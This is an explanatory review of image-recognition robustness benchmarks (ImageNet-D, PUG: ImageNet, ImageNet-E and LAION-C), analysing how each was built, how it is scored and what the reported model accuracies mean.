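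If the remaining 9% of labels are wrong, the accuracy ceiling is roughly 91%, though this may be too high. The workers knew the label before they judged the picture, while a classifier has to choose it from a long list. A worker could also approve a strange-looking bench because a person could sit on it. Some approved pictures may fit another label just as well, which the workers' two questions did not cover.

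Zhang's team did not say how many pictures people rejected after the filter had run, a count that is public for ImageNet-Hard.

The filter also left the set unbalanced. Every category had the same number of prompts, but after filtering, a few categories had many images and most had few. Images with altered backgrounds make up 78% of the set, so a model's total score mostly reflects how it handles them. The score also gives extra weight to objects that the four filter models tended to confuse with others.

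### Scores at release

Zhang's team tested 25 models. The table shows eight of them, with accuracies in percent. It includes two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one with Vicuna as its language model and one with the larger Hermes-Yi-34B.

| Model | Labels to choose from | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Release gap (points) | ImageNet-D after chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 113 or 1,000 | 67.66 | 12.64 | 55.02 | 0.12–0.13 |
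| ViT-L/16 | 113 or 1,000 | 68.67 | 9.27 | 59.40 | 0.08–0.09 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 113 or 1,000 | 67.95 | 21.90 | 46.05 | 0.21–0.22 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2 | 88.77 | 71.96 | 16.81 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA | 2 | 79.32 | 49.65 | 29.67 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2 | 89.08 | 71.95 | 17.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 2 | 86.83 | 72.90 | 13.93 | 0.46 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Hermes-Yi) | 2 | 85.83 | 64.76 | 21.07 | 0.30 |

The 17 ordinary networks scored between 7.43% and 14.40%. CLIP ViT-B/16 did much better than ViT-L/16, although their ImageNet scores are almost the same and three of the four models used for filtering belong to the CLIP family. Here, unlike on ImageNet-Hard, the CLIP family's advantage on unusual pictures outweighs any penalty from the filter. The ordinary networks may have struggled with the images even before filtering, but only CLIP ViT-L/14 has a published score on the unfiltered pool.

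In the ImageNet column, ViT-B/32 scores 65.02%, compared with 75.75% in tests by Taesiri and colleagues, and ResNet-50 is also about ten points lower. Zhang's team may have counted only ImageNet photographs of the 113 categories. That would be a fair reference for ImageNet-D, but then these release gaps would not be strictly comparable with the gaps for ImageNet-Hard.

The team also did not state whether CLIP chose among 113 labels or all 1,000. Two examples in the paper suggest 113. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket" and a painted ladle "mixing/salad bowl", which are ObjectNet's names for classes that ImageNet calls "racket" and "mixing bowl". This is not proof, because the team could have translated ImageNet's names afterwards. The chance correction is almost the same either way, since random guessing gives 0.9% with 113 labels and 0.1% with 1,000.

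### Two labels for the language models

MiniGPT-4's 50-point lead over CLIP ViT-B/16 comes largely from the prompt. For these models, *ImageNet-D* used a prompt that asked for the main object and offered two categories, the correct label and the wrong label to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the most confidence. Since CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every picture in the set, the wrong option was always its own answer.

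To classify the plunger on the badminton court correctly, CLIP ViT-B/16 had to rank "plunger" above every other label in its list, while MiniGPT-4 only had to choose it over "tennis racket". MiniGPT-4 could have mistaken the plunger for a broom and still answered correctly by ruling out the tennis racket.

With two options, random guessing gives 50%. The correction for LLaVA is

(0.4965 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.007

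and for MiniGPT-4 it is

(0.7196 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.439

LLaVA did no better than chance on the two-choice test, and MiniGPT-4 scored a little under halfway between chance (50%) and 100%. The two-choice format raises scores considerably. A model that recognised 21% of the pictures, about as many as CLIP ViT-B/16, and guessed on the rest would score 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5, or about 60%. The larger LLaVA-NeXT scored 64.76%, about three times CLIP's accuracy, but it could be only slightly better at recognising the pictures.

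Even the corrected scores are not really comparable with CLIP's. Having only two options gives a model a lot of information about the answer, and the correction removes only the benefit of lucky guesses. On the other hand, the wrong option is unusually tempting, especially for models that use CLIP's image network, and this lowers their scores. LLaVA scored 52.89% on altered backgrounds, but 40.53% on textures and 36.28% on materials. A model that merely failed to recognise the object would score about 50%, so LLaVA must often have chosen CLIP's mistake over the right answer.

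The printed prompt also lists the correct category first every time, and the team did not mention shuffling the order. Any tendency to favour the first option would raise a model's score. LLaVA's results on textures and materials rule out a strong tendency of this kind for that model, but not for the others.

The ImageNet scores of these models almost certainly used the same two-choice format, though the paper doesn't say so. It is the only format the paper describes for language models. LLaVA-1.5 also scored 89.08% on ImageNet, against 74.64% for CLIP ViT-L/14. Because LLaVA-1.5 depends on CLIP's image network, it would be unlikely to lead by 14 points if both models had to choose from the full list of labels.

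On that assumption, the release gaps for the language models seem to understate the drop. Guessing scores 50% on a two-choice test, so each point lost is twice as large a share of the range between chance and a perfect score. On a scale corrected for this, LLaVA's drop of 29.67 points becomes 59, about the same as ViT-L/16's, and MiniGPT-4's 16.81 becomes 34. The claim that the newer models lost only 14 to 30 points is arithmetically correct but misleading about how far their accuracy fell.

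The score also depends on the language model. The version of LLaVA-NeXT with the larger language model scored eight points lower than the other version. Zhang's team noted that it beats LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, but trails it on ImageNet-D. They took this as a sign that ImageNet-D measures something different. There may be a simpler explanation, since answers to two-choice questions depend partly on how each language model handles short lists of options.

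### Training on the same generator

Zhang's team also tried to raise the scores, mostly without success. Four training methods that distort or restyle images made ResNet-50 more resistant to the synthetic damage in ImageNet-C, but lowered its ImageNet-D accuracy from 10.22% to between 8.75% and 10.09%. Replacing a vision transformer with a newer design, Swin Transformer or ConvNeXt, improved accuracy on altered backgrounds but slightly reduced it on textures and materials. Training ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K, a much larger dataset, before the usual ImageNet training improved accuracy on backgrounds, textures and materials. That fits the 2020 finding by Taori and colleagues that only more varied training data helped.

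Pictures from the same generator made a far bigger difference. The team collected 111,098 pictures that the filter models had classified correctly, called them "Synthetic-easy", and added them to ImageNet's training images. They trained an existing ResNet-18, a small 2015 network, for ten more passes through the data. As a control, they trained another copy with as many extra ImageNet photographs in the same mix of categories.

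| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Easy pictures from Stable Diffusion | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

A ResNet-18's score on ImageNet-D more than tripled, putting it ahead of CLIP ViT-B/16. The gap between its ImageNet and ImageNet-D scores shrank from 47.08 points to 28.70, so the extra pictures closed 39% of it. They closed only 11% of the gap on ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs. Extra ImageNet photographs did not narrow either gap.

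The team read the result as evidence that generated pictures make good training material. The ObjectNet score gives this some support, since it ended 1.34 points above the control's. But most of the gain did not carry over to real photographs, which suggests that the network learned something specific to these pictures. This could be the look of Stable Diffusion's output or the content of the prompts. The easy pictures came from the same combinations of object and setting as the hard ones, so the network may have trained on other pictures of a bench in a swimming pool, for example. Training on another generator's pictures of the same prompts would have distinguished between these explanations, but the team did not try that.

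A later model could gain on ImageNet-D without getting better at recognising objects. Stable Diffusion pictures have spread widely online since 2022, often next to the prompts that produced them, and web-trained models probably learn from some of them. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps. The ResNet-18 experiment shows that direct exposure can have a large effect, but the network still got 72% of the pictures wrong.

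### Later scores

At least two later tests used the benchmark, both with models from 2024 or earlier. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares CLIP models with LLaVA on ImageNet-D to study how the image and text sides of a model work together. LLaVA contains a CLIP image network, so any difference must come from what happens after that network processes the picture or, if the two models choose from lists of different lengths, from the answer format. If LLaVA had only two choices, guessing alone could give it an advantage of nearly 50 points.

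The other test is a tutorial from Voxel51, a company that makes software for inspecting image datasets. In *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, Sahota (2025) reports that AIMv2, a family of vision models from Apple, beat CLIP at zero-shot classification. This result means little if the baseline was one of the three CLIP filter models. CLIP ViT-B/16, at 21.90%, is a better baseline. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-D* describes a copy with 4,838 images instead of 4,835, a difference too small to affect a comparison.

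The papers by Bolya and colleagues and by Siméoni and colleagues, which supplied the recent ImageNet-A scores, do not include ImageNet-D. Neither of the two later tests covers SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder or a multimodal language model from 2025 or 2026, so they don't show how much of the gap such models have closed. ImageNet-D was far from saturated at release, when the best of the 25 models had a corrected score of 0.46. A model could score 80% in the two-choice format by recognising 60% of the pictures and guessing on the rest, so a new result at that level would not indicate near-mastery.

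Later scores reported for ImageNet-D may refer to an unrelated dataset of the same name, introduced in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). That dataset uses pictures from DomainNet, which covers six styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches, and it matches 164 DomainNet classes to 463 ImageNet classes. Its scoring is lenient for some classes, since a model is correct on a picture labelled "bird" if it names any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes. Scores from before March 2024 can only refer to this older dataset.

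## PUG: ImageNet and ImageNet-E: changing one factor at a time

A model may misclassify a generated picture of a bench in a swimming pool because of the water, an oddly drawn bench, or an unusual angle. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs another picture of the same bench, from the same angle, in an ordinary place. If the model recognises the bench there, the pool caused the mistake. Filtered sets rarely contain such pairs, because the filter discards pictures that models classify correctly.

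The makers of two 2023 benchmarks, PUG: ImageNet and ImageNet-E, produced such pairs on purpose.

### 122 pictures of each object

Researchers at Meta, the Mila institute and the Université de Montréal released PUG: ImageNet in August 2023 as one of four datasets in *PUG* (2023). PUG stands for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, after the Unreal Engine, which many video games run on. The team used a virtual camera to photograph 724 3D objects from 151 ImageNet classes, such as toasters, goldfish and jeeps. By default, each object stands on an empty salt flat, and the team changed one setting at a time while keeping the others at their defaults.

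The published settings are 64 backgrounds, 18 camera angles, 18 object orientations, six sizes, nine textures and seven lights. That makes 122 pictures for each of the 724 objects, or 88,328 in total, the exact size of the set. More than half of the pictures vary the background.

Yaw turns the object around the vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways. The team rotated the camera and the object separately.

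Changing one setting at a time keeps the set small but leaves out combinations. A model may recognise a small toaster and an upside-down toaster and still miss a small upside-down one. A sister dataset, PUG: Animals, includes every combination of its settings and needs 215,040 pictures for only 70 animals.

The team tested the models without retraining them. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. CLIP B/32 and L/14 are the smaller and larger CLIP networks, and the column headings show how many image-caption pairs each trained on. Meta's DINOv2 trained on 142 million images without labels or captions.

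| What changes | Images | ResNet-50 | Swin | DINOv2 | CLIP B/32, 400M | CLIP B/32, 2B | CLIP L/14, 400M | CLIP L/14, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ImageNet photographs) | 50,000 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Camera yaw | 4,344 | 38.1 | 56.0 | 45.6 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Camera pitch | 4,344 | 33.1 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 39.8 | 34.9 |
| Camera roll | 4,344 | 26.9 | 41.8 | 37.4 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 35.7 | 28.2 |
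| Object yaw | 4,344 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 43.8 | 51.8 | 50.3 |
| Object pitch | 4,344 | 23.6 | 35.3 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 26.3 |
| Object roll | 4,344 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| Size | 4,344 | 35.7 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 40.1 | 42.2 | 50.6 | 46.8 |
| Texture | 6,516 | 27.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 41.1 | 39.4 |
| Light | 5,068 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
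| Background | 46,336 | 29.5 | 42.0 | 30.9 | 24.4 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 30.8 |

ResNet-50 scores 81.5% on ImageNet here, compared with about 76% in older tests, because the team used a version with a newer training recipe.

ResNet-50 scores 43 points below its ImageNet result even when the object only turns on the spot, one of the mildest changes. Ordinary photographs show chairs and toasters from all sides, so yaw alone can hardly explain a drop that large. Much of it must come from something common to all the pictures, such as the rendering, the quality of the 3D objects or the salt flat. The natural baseline would be the score on objects with every setting at its default. The set includes such pictures, since one of the nine textures is the object's own, but the team did not report a separate score for them. Without that score, the differences between rows are more informative than the gap to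 ImageNet. For all seven models in the table, changes in yaw and size lower the score least and changes in light lower it most.

### Why light is so hard

Accuracy under changed light ranged from 3.3% to 19.1%, excluding one model with a suspect score. *PUG* describes this factor as light intensity, but the seven values it lists are colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. A banana under pure blue light loses the colour that makes it easy to recognise.

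The experiment behind this result also has a design flaw. When the team changed size, texture or angle, the object stood on the salt flat, but for light they moved it to a scene called "Opera", so the light pictures differ from the others in both scene and lighting. The background pictures include "Opera" under ordinary light. Comparing these with the light pictures would isolate the effect of the light's colour, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

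An earlier study, *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022), found almost the opposite. It also varied one factor at a time, using more than seven million rendered images of 54 kinds of object. Changing the colour of the light lowered models' scores by only two to three points on average, compared with 42 to 50 for pose. The researchers suggested that light is easy because common training methods already shift the colours of images at random. Pose is harder to imitate by altering pixels. Unlike the models in *PUG*, theirs had also trained on rendered objects in a standard setting before the test. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which is typical, but light is not always hard for vision models.

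Oddly, the four models that *PUG* lists as trained on ImageNet alone had higher light scores (8.9% to 19.1%) than the eight trained on larger collections (3.3% to 7.8%). *PUG* does not discuss this gap, which could come from differences in training recipes instead of the data.

The suspect score belongs to BLIP, an image-text model from 2022. It scored between 0.4% and 0.9% on every factor, close to the 0.66% expected from random guessing among 151 labels. A fault in the set-up is a more likely explanation than BLIP being unable to recognise anything. The scores are also weak evidence that the image-text models chose among 151 labels, not 1,000, which would give CLIP an advantage if ResNet-50 had to choose from the full list.

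### Does ImageNet accuracy predict robustness?

The PUG team found no statistically significant correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on any factor in PUG: ImageNet. For example, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images beat Swin on ImageNet, 84.3% to 83.6%, but scored lower than Swin on every factor.

The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence, however, because the sample was probably too small to detect even a fairly strong relationship. The published p-values are consistent with a sample of nine models, for which a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The highest of the ten correlations was 0.61, for camera roll, and eight were positive. The sample may also have mixed ordinary classifiers with zero-shot models, which tend to have lower ImageNet scores for the same robustness.

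By contrast, in Li and colleagues' larger comparison on ImageNet-E, discussed below, models with higher accuracy on the original photographs generally lost less accuracy when the photographs changed.

### More data against a larger network

CLIP models allow a cleaner test because *PUG* includes the same network trained on 400 million and on two billion image-caption pairs. If the newer benchmarks saturate simply because companies train on more data, this fivefold increase should raise accuracy noticeably. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

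| Score | B/32, five times the data | L/14, five times the data | B/32 replaced by L/14, 400M pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +3.7 | +2.5 | +9.9 |
| Camera roll | +2.0 | −7.5 | +13.6 |
| Size | +2.1 | −3.8 | +10.5 |
| Object roll | +0.9 | −1.1 | +5.5 |
| Texture | +0.3 | −1.7 | +6.7 |
| Background | +1.6 | −2.2 | +8.6 |
| Light | −2.4 | +0.5 | −1.4 |

The smaller network gained 3.7 points on ImageNet and less than that on every factor. Its 0.3-point gain on texture is about 20 images out of 6,516, too few to be meaningful. The gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on backgrounds widened from 38.5 points to 40.6, and the gap for texture widened from 28.5 to 31.9. Extra data therefore improved this model's ImageNet accuracy but made it less robust by the measure used for the other benchmarks.

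The larger network did worse on nine of the ten factors after training on more data, although it improved on ImageNet. Each comparison rests on a single training run, and the runs may have differed in more than the amount of data, but a loss of 7.5 points on camera roll is hard to dismiss. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a CLIP model trained on two billion images had robustness gaps similar to those of the other models they tested.

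Switching to the larger network raised every score except light. Much of the gain was again general improvement, since only camera yaw, camera roll, object yaw and size rose by more than the 9.9 points gained on ImageNet. The gap with ImageNet widened on the other six factors. These results suggest that web-scale data alone, at least up to two billion pairs, would not have saturated PUG: ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, web-scale training came with a sudden jump.

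### Editing real photographs

Li, Chen and colleagues (CVPR 2023) made *ImageNet-E* by editing photographs with a diffusion model instead of rendering images, so every changed picture has an original to compare it with.

The method requires a mask, an outline that separates the object from its surroundings. Another dataset, ImageNet-S, supplies these for some photographs. To change an object's size, position or direction, the procedure has three steps:

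1. Cut out the object and fill the hole with invented background.
2. Shrink, move or rotate the cut-out.
3. Blend the cut-out into the empty background.

Simply pasting the cut-out would leave hard edges, so the last step uses the diffusion model. The program adds noise to the empty background and lets the model remove it over 25 steps. After each step, it puts the object back in with a matching amount of noise:

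new picture = M × object + (1 − M) × background

M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. As the model removes the noise, it adjusts the background to fit the object, which smooths the seam.

To change the background, the model keeps the object in place and redraws its surroundings over 50 steps. At each step, the program adjusts the picture towards a simpler or busier background. It measures busyness by using a Fourier transform to split the picture into coarse and fine patterns, then adding up their strengths. Edges and dense textures raise the total.

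Li's team applied 11 edits to 4,352 photographs of animals from 373 classes, which gives 47,872 images. One edit is a control that adds noise and then removes it without steering the background.

The drop for each edit is the accuracy on the original photographs minus the accuracy on the edited ones. The originals are easy, and ResNet-50 classifies 92.69% of them correctly. CLIP ViT-L/14 is zero-shot, and EfficientNet-L2 had the highest score when ImageNet-Hard was released. The last column shows how much of ResNet-50's drop EfficientNet-L2 avoids.

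| Edit | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | EfficientNet-L2 | Share of ResNet-50's drop closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals (%) | 92.69 | 95.96 | 87.61 | 97.63 | – |
| Control, no steering | 1.97 | 0.79 | 4.35 | 1.26 | – |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 4.46 | 11.04 | 3.50 | 52% |
| Busier background | 13.35 | 6.23 | 14.46 | 4.06 | 70% |
| Background made to fool a classifier | 29.92 | 21.44 | 33.69 | 12.73 | 57% |
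| Background from another photograph | 13.34 | 8.25 | 18.35 | 6.90 | 48% |
| Object as large as possible | 2.71 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 0.71 | 74% |
| Object fills 10% of the picture | 7.25 | 3.16 | 11.67 | 2.27 | 69% |
| Object fills 8% | 10.51 | 5.04 | 15.09 | 2.79 | 73% |
| Object fills 5% | 21.26 | 12.34 | 23.66 | 5.01 | 76% |
| Random position | 26.46 | 15.38 | 27.19 | 6.03 | 77% |
| Random rotation | 25.12 | 12.60 | 18.05 | 4.55 | 82% |
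| Average without the control | 15.72 | 8.99 | 17.50 | 4.85 | 69% |

An object that nearly fills the frame has no room to move, so Li's team shrank each animal to 5% of the picture before moving it. Most of the drop reported for position is therefore due to size. ResNet-50 loses 26.46 points, but shrinking the animal accounts for 21.26 of them and moving it for only about five. For EfficientNet-L2, moving the animal accounts for about one point.

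In the hardest background edit, a classifier guides the diffusion model toward a background that makes the classifier mislabel the image. The classifier's role is similar to that of a filter model. This edit accounts for about a quarter of EfficientNet-L2's average drop.

### What single-factor results reveal

Splitting the scores by factor exposed failures that older benchmarks had missed. Li's team tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with artificial textures, which were meant to make it rely on shape. It beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C but lost 24.23 points when the animal shrank to 5%, while the ordinary version lost 21.26. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny malicious changes to pixels, raised the average drop from 15.72 points to 18.99.

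ImageNet-E also reports an attempt to fix ResNet-50's weakness on new backgrounds by swapping the backgrounds of 8,781 training images at random during training. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E. The gain was larger on ordinary photographs, so the change improved the classifier without making it noticeably more robust to the edits.

CLIP did surprisingly badly on ImageNet-E, although it had a large advantage over ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labels lost 11.05 points on average, while the CLIP version of the same network lost 19.21. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowered its ImageNet-A score from 50.1% to 35.3% but raised its ImageNet-E score from 62.1% to 77.2%. Li's team concluded that ImageNet-E resembles ImageNet more than other robustness sets do. That makes it a useful complement to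 them, because it shows CLIP's sensitivity to small animals and unfamiliar backgrounds separately from its strength on drawings and odd photographs.

### Are the pictures realistic enough?

An artificial picture can be hard for a model because the changed factor is hard or because the model is unused to artificial pictures. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) raise the second concern in *ObjectCompose* about PUG and similar rendered sets, which they say "lack in realism". They also argue that ImageNet-E's measure of busyness gives little control over what the new background contains. Their method keeps the object from a real photograph and uses a diffusion model to generate a new background from a written description, such as one of a different landscape.

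Li's team tested the objection in four ways:

- **A control edit.** Adding and removing noise cost the 14 ordinary classifiers in the main comparison between 0.7 and 2.1 points.
- **Image statistics.** They compared the images with real ImageNet photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two collections have similar visual features. ImageNet-E's swapped backgrounds scored 15.57, while ImageNet-9, an older set made by cutting and pasting, scored 34.99.
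- **Novelty detectors.** Two programs that flag unfamiliar images gave ImageNet-E about the same scores as ImageNet.
- **Recalibration.** Adjusting a network's internal statistics to the test images usually helps when they come from a different source. For ResNet-50 it changed accuracy on ImageNet-E by less than 0.1 points.

The control is the most convincing of these tests for ordinary classifiers, but it is less convincing for CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP models lost between 3.2 and 6.0 points on the control alone, and for CLIP ViT-L/14 this loss was a quarter of its average drop. Part of CLIP's drop in accuracy may therefore reflect sensitivity to traces of the editing. The other tests measure overall similarity and could miss local flaws, such as a faint seam around the animal. Li's team acknowledged that diffusion models produced strange pictures of people, which is why the set contains only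 animals. They repeated the experiment on 10,919 photographs from 919 classes and reached the same conclusions.

PUG's evidence on this point is weaker. The team found that a ResNet-101 gave at least one correct answer in all but three classes. They argued that if a network recognises objects of a class in at least one setting, its failures in other settings are probably due to the changed factor. The published percentages are consistent with a check on the background pictures alone, with about 320 pictures in a typical class. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would get at least one picture right in about 27% of classes that size. The per-class results also suggest that some objects are of poor quality. The ResNet-101 recognised every soccer ball but only 13% of bicycles and 6% of jeeps. According to the datasheet, quality varies significantly between objects, and the team did not remove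 pictures in which something blocks the view.

Other evidence supports PUG's conclusion about pose better than its own check does. Ibrahim and colleagues' models had trained on rendered objects, so they were familiar with how the images looked, but their accuracy still fell by more than 40 points when the pose changed. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) uses real photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable to measure how closely CLIP ViT-B/32 matches each view to ten text descriptions. The matches changed significantly as the toys turned. So orientation affects CLIP even when the images aren't rendered, although three toys are too few to show how much accuracy it loses.

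### Which factors have saturated

There seem to be no published factor-by-factor scores on PUG: ImageNet for image-text or multimodal language models from 2024 to 2026. The recent comparisons of SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and DINOv3 that supplied the later ImageNet-A scores include neither PUG: ImageNet nor ImageNet-E. The detailed results in the original ImageNet-E paper stop at CLIP and EfficientNet-L2, though someone may have tested newer models elsewhere. It is therefore unknown how much of either gap today's models have closed.

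The 2023 scores show that factors can saturate at different times. On ImageNet-E, enlarging the animal no longer separated good models when the benchmark came out. ViT-B lost 0.62 points and EfficientNet-L2 lost 0.71, both less than they lost on the control. EfficientNet-L2 still lost between two and three points when the animal was shrunk to 10% or 8% of the picture, which leaves little room for improvement. There was more room for improvement on backgrounds. EfficientNet-L2's drop was 82% smaller than ResNet-50's for rotation but only 48% smaller for backgrounds taken from other photographs.

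EfficientNet-L2 dates from 2020, three years before ImageNet-E, yet its average drop was already 69% smaller than ResNet-50's. Network size mattered most. Reducing the input from 800 to 475 pixels raised EfficientNet-L2's average drop only from 4.85 to 5.30 points. The extra training data used for this family barely helped the smallest version, whose drop went from 16.12 to 16.07 points, but it cut the much larger B7's drop from 10.16 to 8.06.

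No factor on PUG: ImageNet was close to saturation at release. The best scores were 56.9% for object yaw, 52.9% for size, 42.9% for texture, 42.0% for background and 19.1% for light. The team did not measure human accuracy, so the ceiling is unknown, but blocked views and low-quality objects must lower it. Yaw and size would probably saturate first, since models already do best on them and photographs on the web show objects from many sides and distances. The trend in the CLIP models gives no reason to expect quick progress on light.

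A later test that reports only a total score for PUG: ImageNet would hide most of the differences between factors. Swin's average score, weighted by the number of images, is 42.0%, the same as its score on backgrounds alone. If Swin classified every camera-angle image correctly, its score on that factor would rise by roughly 52 points, but its total would rise by less than eight.

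## LAION-C: distortions designed for models trained on web data

PUG: ImageNet and ImageNet-E vary features that also vary in ordinary photographs, such as size, angle and background. A large enough set of web training images will include most of these changes. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, looked for distortions that are rare on the web. They released the benchmark in June 2025 as a successor to ImageNet-C, the 2019 set of photographs with synthetic distortions, including compression, at five strengths.

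ImageNet-C suited models trained only on ImageNet. Distortions such as blur, noise and heavy compression were rare in their training photographs, so the test images were out-of-distribution, meaning that they differed in kind from the training images. LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public collections of 400 million and two billion image-caption pairs from the web, contain many blurry, grainy and over-compressed pictures. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it generalises or because it saw similar distortions in training, and its score doesn't show which.

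### Three comparisons with web data

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures for noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The search doesn't show how common such pictures are. The paper describes no matching search for LAION-C's distortions, at least two of which resemble things people post online, namely photomosaics and glitch art. The code for the "Glitched" distortion borrows from a public tool for making glitch art.

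The second comparison is of difficulty. Li and colleagues cut ImageNet-C down to the same 16 broad classes as LAION-C and ran the same models on both. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off, while scores on LAION-C stayed low and differed widely between models. The team reasons that if models nearly solve one test and struggle with another, the second is probably less familiar. But a test can also be hard because the pictures have lost the information needed to answer. All-black pictures, for example, would be extremely hard to classify however often they appeared on the web.

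The third comparison is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the measure that ImageNet-E's makers used to check their edits. A network turns every picture in a collection into a list of numbers. For each collection, a program computes the average list, μ, and a table of how the numbers vary together, Σ. The distance between two collections is

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The Fréchet distance between two image sets is zero when the averages and the variation of their features match. Using features from a CLIP-trained ViT-B, the LAION-C team measured a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. These values depend on the network, so they can't be compared with the distances reported for ImageNet-E.

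The FID result is the most direct of the three, but it has two weaknesses. LAION-C contains only 16 kinds of object, which would put it further from LAION even without distortion. The paper gives no distance for the undistorted photographs, which would have shown how much this matters. CLIP may also have learned to ignore blur and noise, in which case its numbers would make ImageNet-C look close to LAION even if those effects were rare there. LAION-C's distortions are very likely rarer on the web than blur, but nobody has counted them.

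### Six distortions at five strengths

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Random rectangles slide sideways and the colour channels drift apart | 4 rectangles, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 rectangles, shifted by 200% |
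| Vertical Lines | Short, bent vertical strokes in the local average colour replace the image | 224 columns, strokes 1 pixel tall | 60 columns, strokes 8 pixels tall |
| Geometric Shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover it | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs, 16 pixels wide, cover it | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid become lighter or darker | Shifts of 50 | Shifts of 150 to 255 |

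The paper also describes the Mosaic numbers as grid size, but only tile width is consistent with how accuracy falls from level to level.

The Mosaic and Stickers distortions add misleading local detail, so a model has to use the whole picture. Glitched and Vertical Lines destroy the texture that many networks rely on. Geometric Shapes tests whether a model can complete a partly hidden object, which human infants can do. The shapes hide 62% of the object at the weakest level and 93% at the strongest, while the stickers hide 66% at the weakest and 92% at the strongest.

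The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, because people can't choose among 1,000 labels in an experiment. They kept 273 photographs per broad class and checked by hand that none showed objects from two classes, which should make the labels much cleaner than ImageNet-Hard's. The benchmark's 131,040 images come from only 4,368 photographs, each shown under six distortions at five levels.

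The team set the distortion levels so that accuracy would be nearly perfect at the easiest level and either people or a ViT-B would fall to chance (6.25% with 16 classes) at the hardest. ViT-H, a larger CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, stayed above chance on some distortions, scoring 56.6% on the strongest Luminance Checkerboard images and 47.1% on the strongest Glitched images.

Li and colleagues began with a larger pool of distortions, found that current models handled the simpler ones easily, and kept those that were hard enough. LAION-C's difficulty at release is therefore partly a result of selection. However, they selected whole distortions rather than using a model to filter individual images, and this probably doesn't favour any model family as strongly as a filter such as ImageNet-Hard's does.

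### Scores at release

The LAION-C team tested 58 vision networks and reported detailed scores for 16. To score a network with 1,000 outputs on 16 classes, they grouped the ImageNet classes under those 16, averaged the network's probabilities within each group, and took the group with the highest average as its prediction. Adding the probabilities would have favoured groups with many members, such as dogs.

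GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both multimodal language models from 2024, were tested on 48,000 of the images. The prompt listed the 16 classes with examples and required a one-word answer. All the CLIP networks had also been trained on ImageNet labels, so their scores are not zero-shot. Accuracies are top-1, in percent.

| Model or observer | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | LAION-C, 16 classes | LAION-C after chance correction |
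|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 0.15 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 85.4 | 36.4 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 47.1 | 0.44 |
| BEiTv2-L | 87.4 | 47.7 | 0.44 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 88.6 | 57.3 | 0.54 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 88.3 | 57.8 | 0.55 |
| EVA02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 | 0.65 |
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 | 0.51 |
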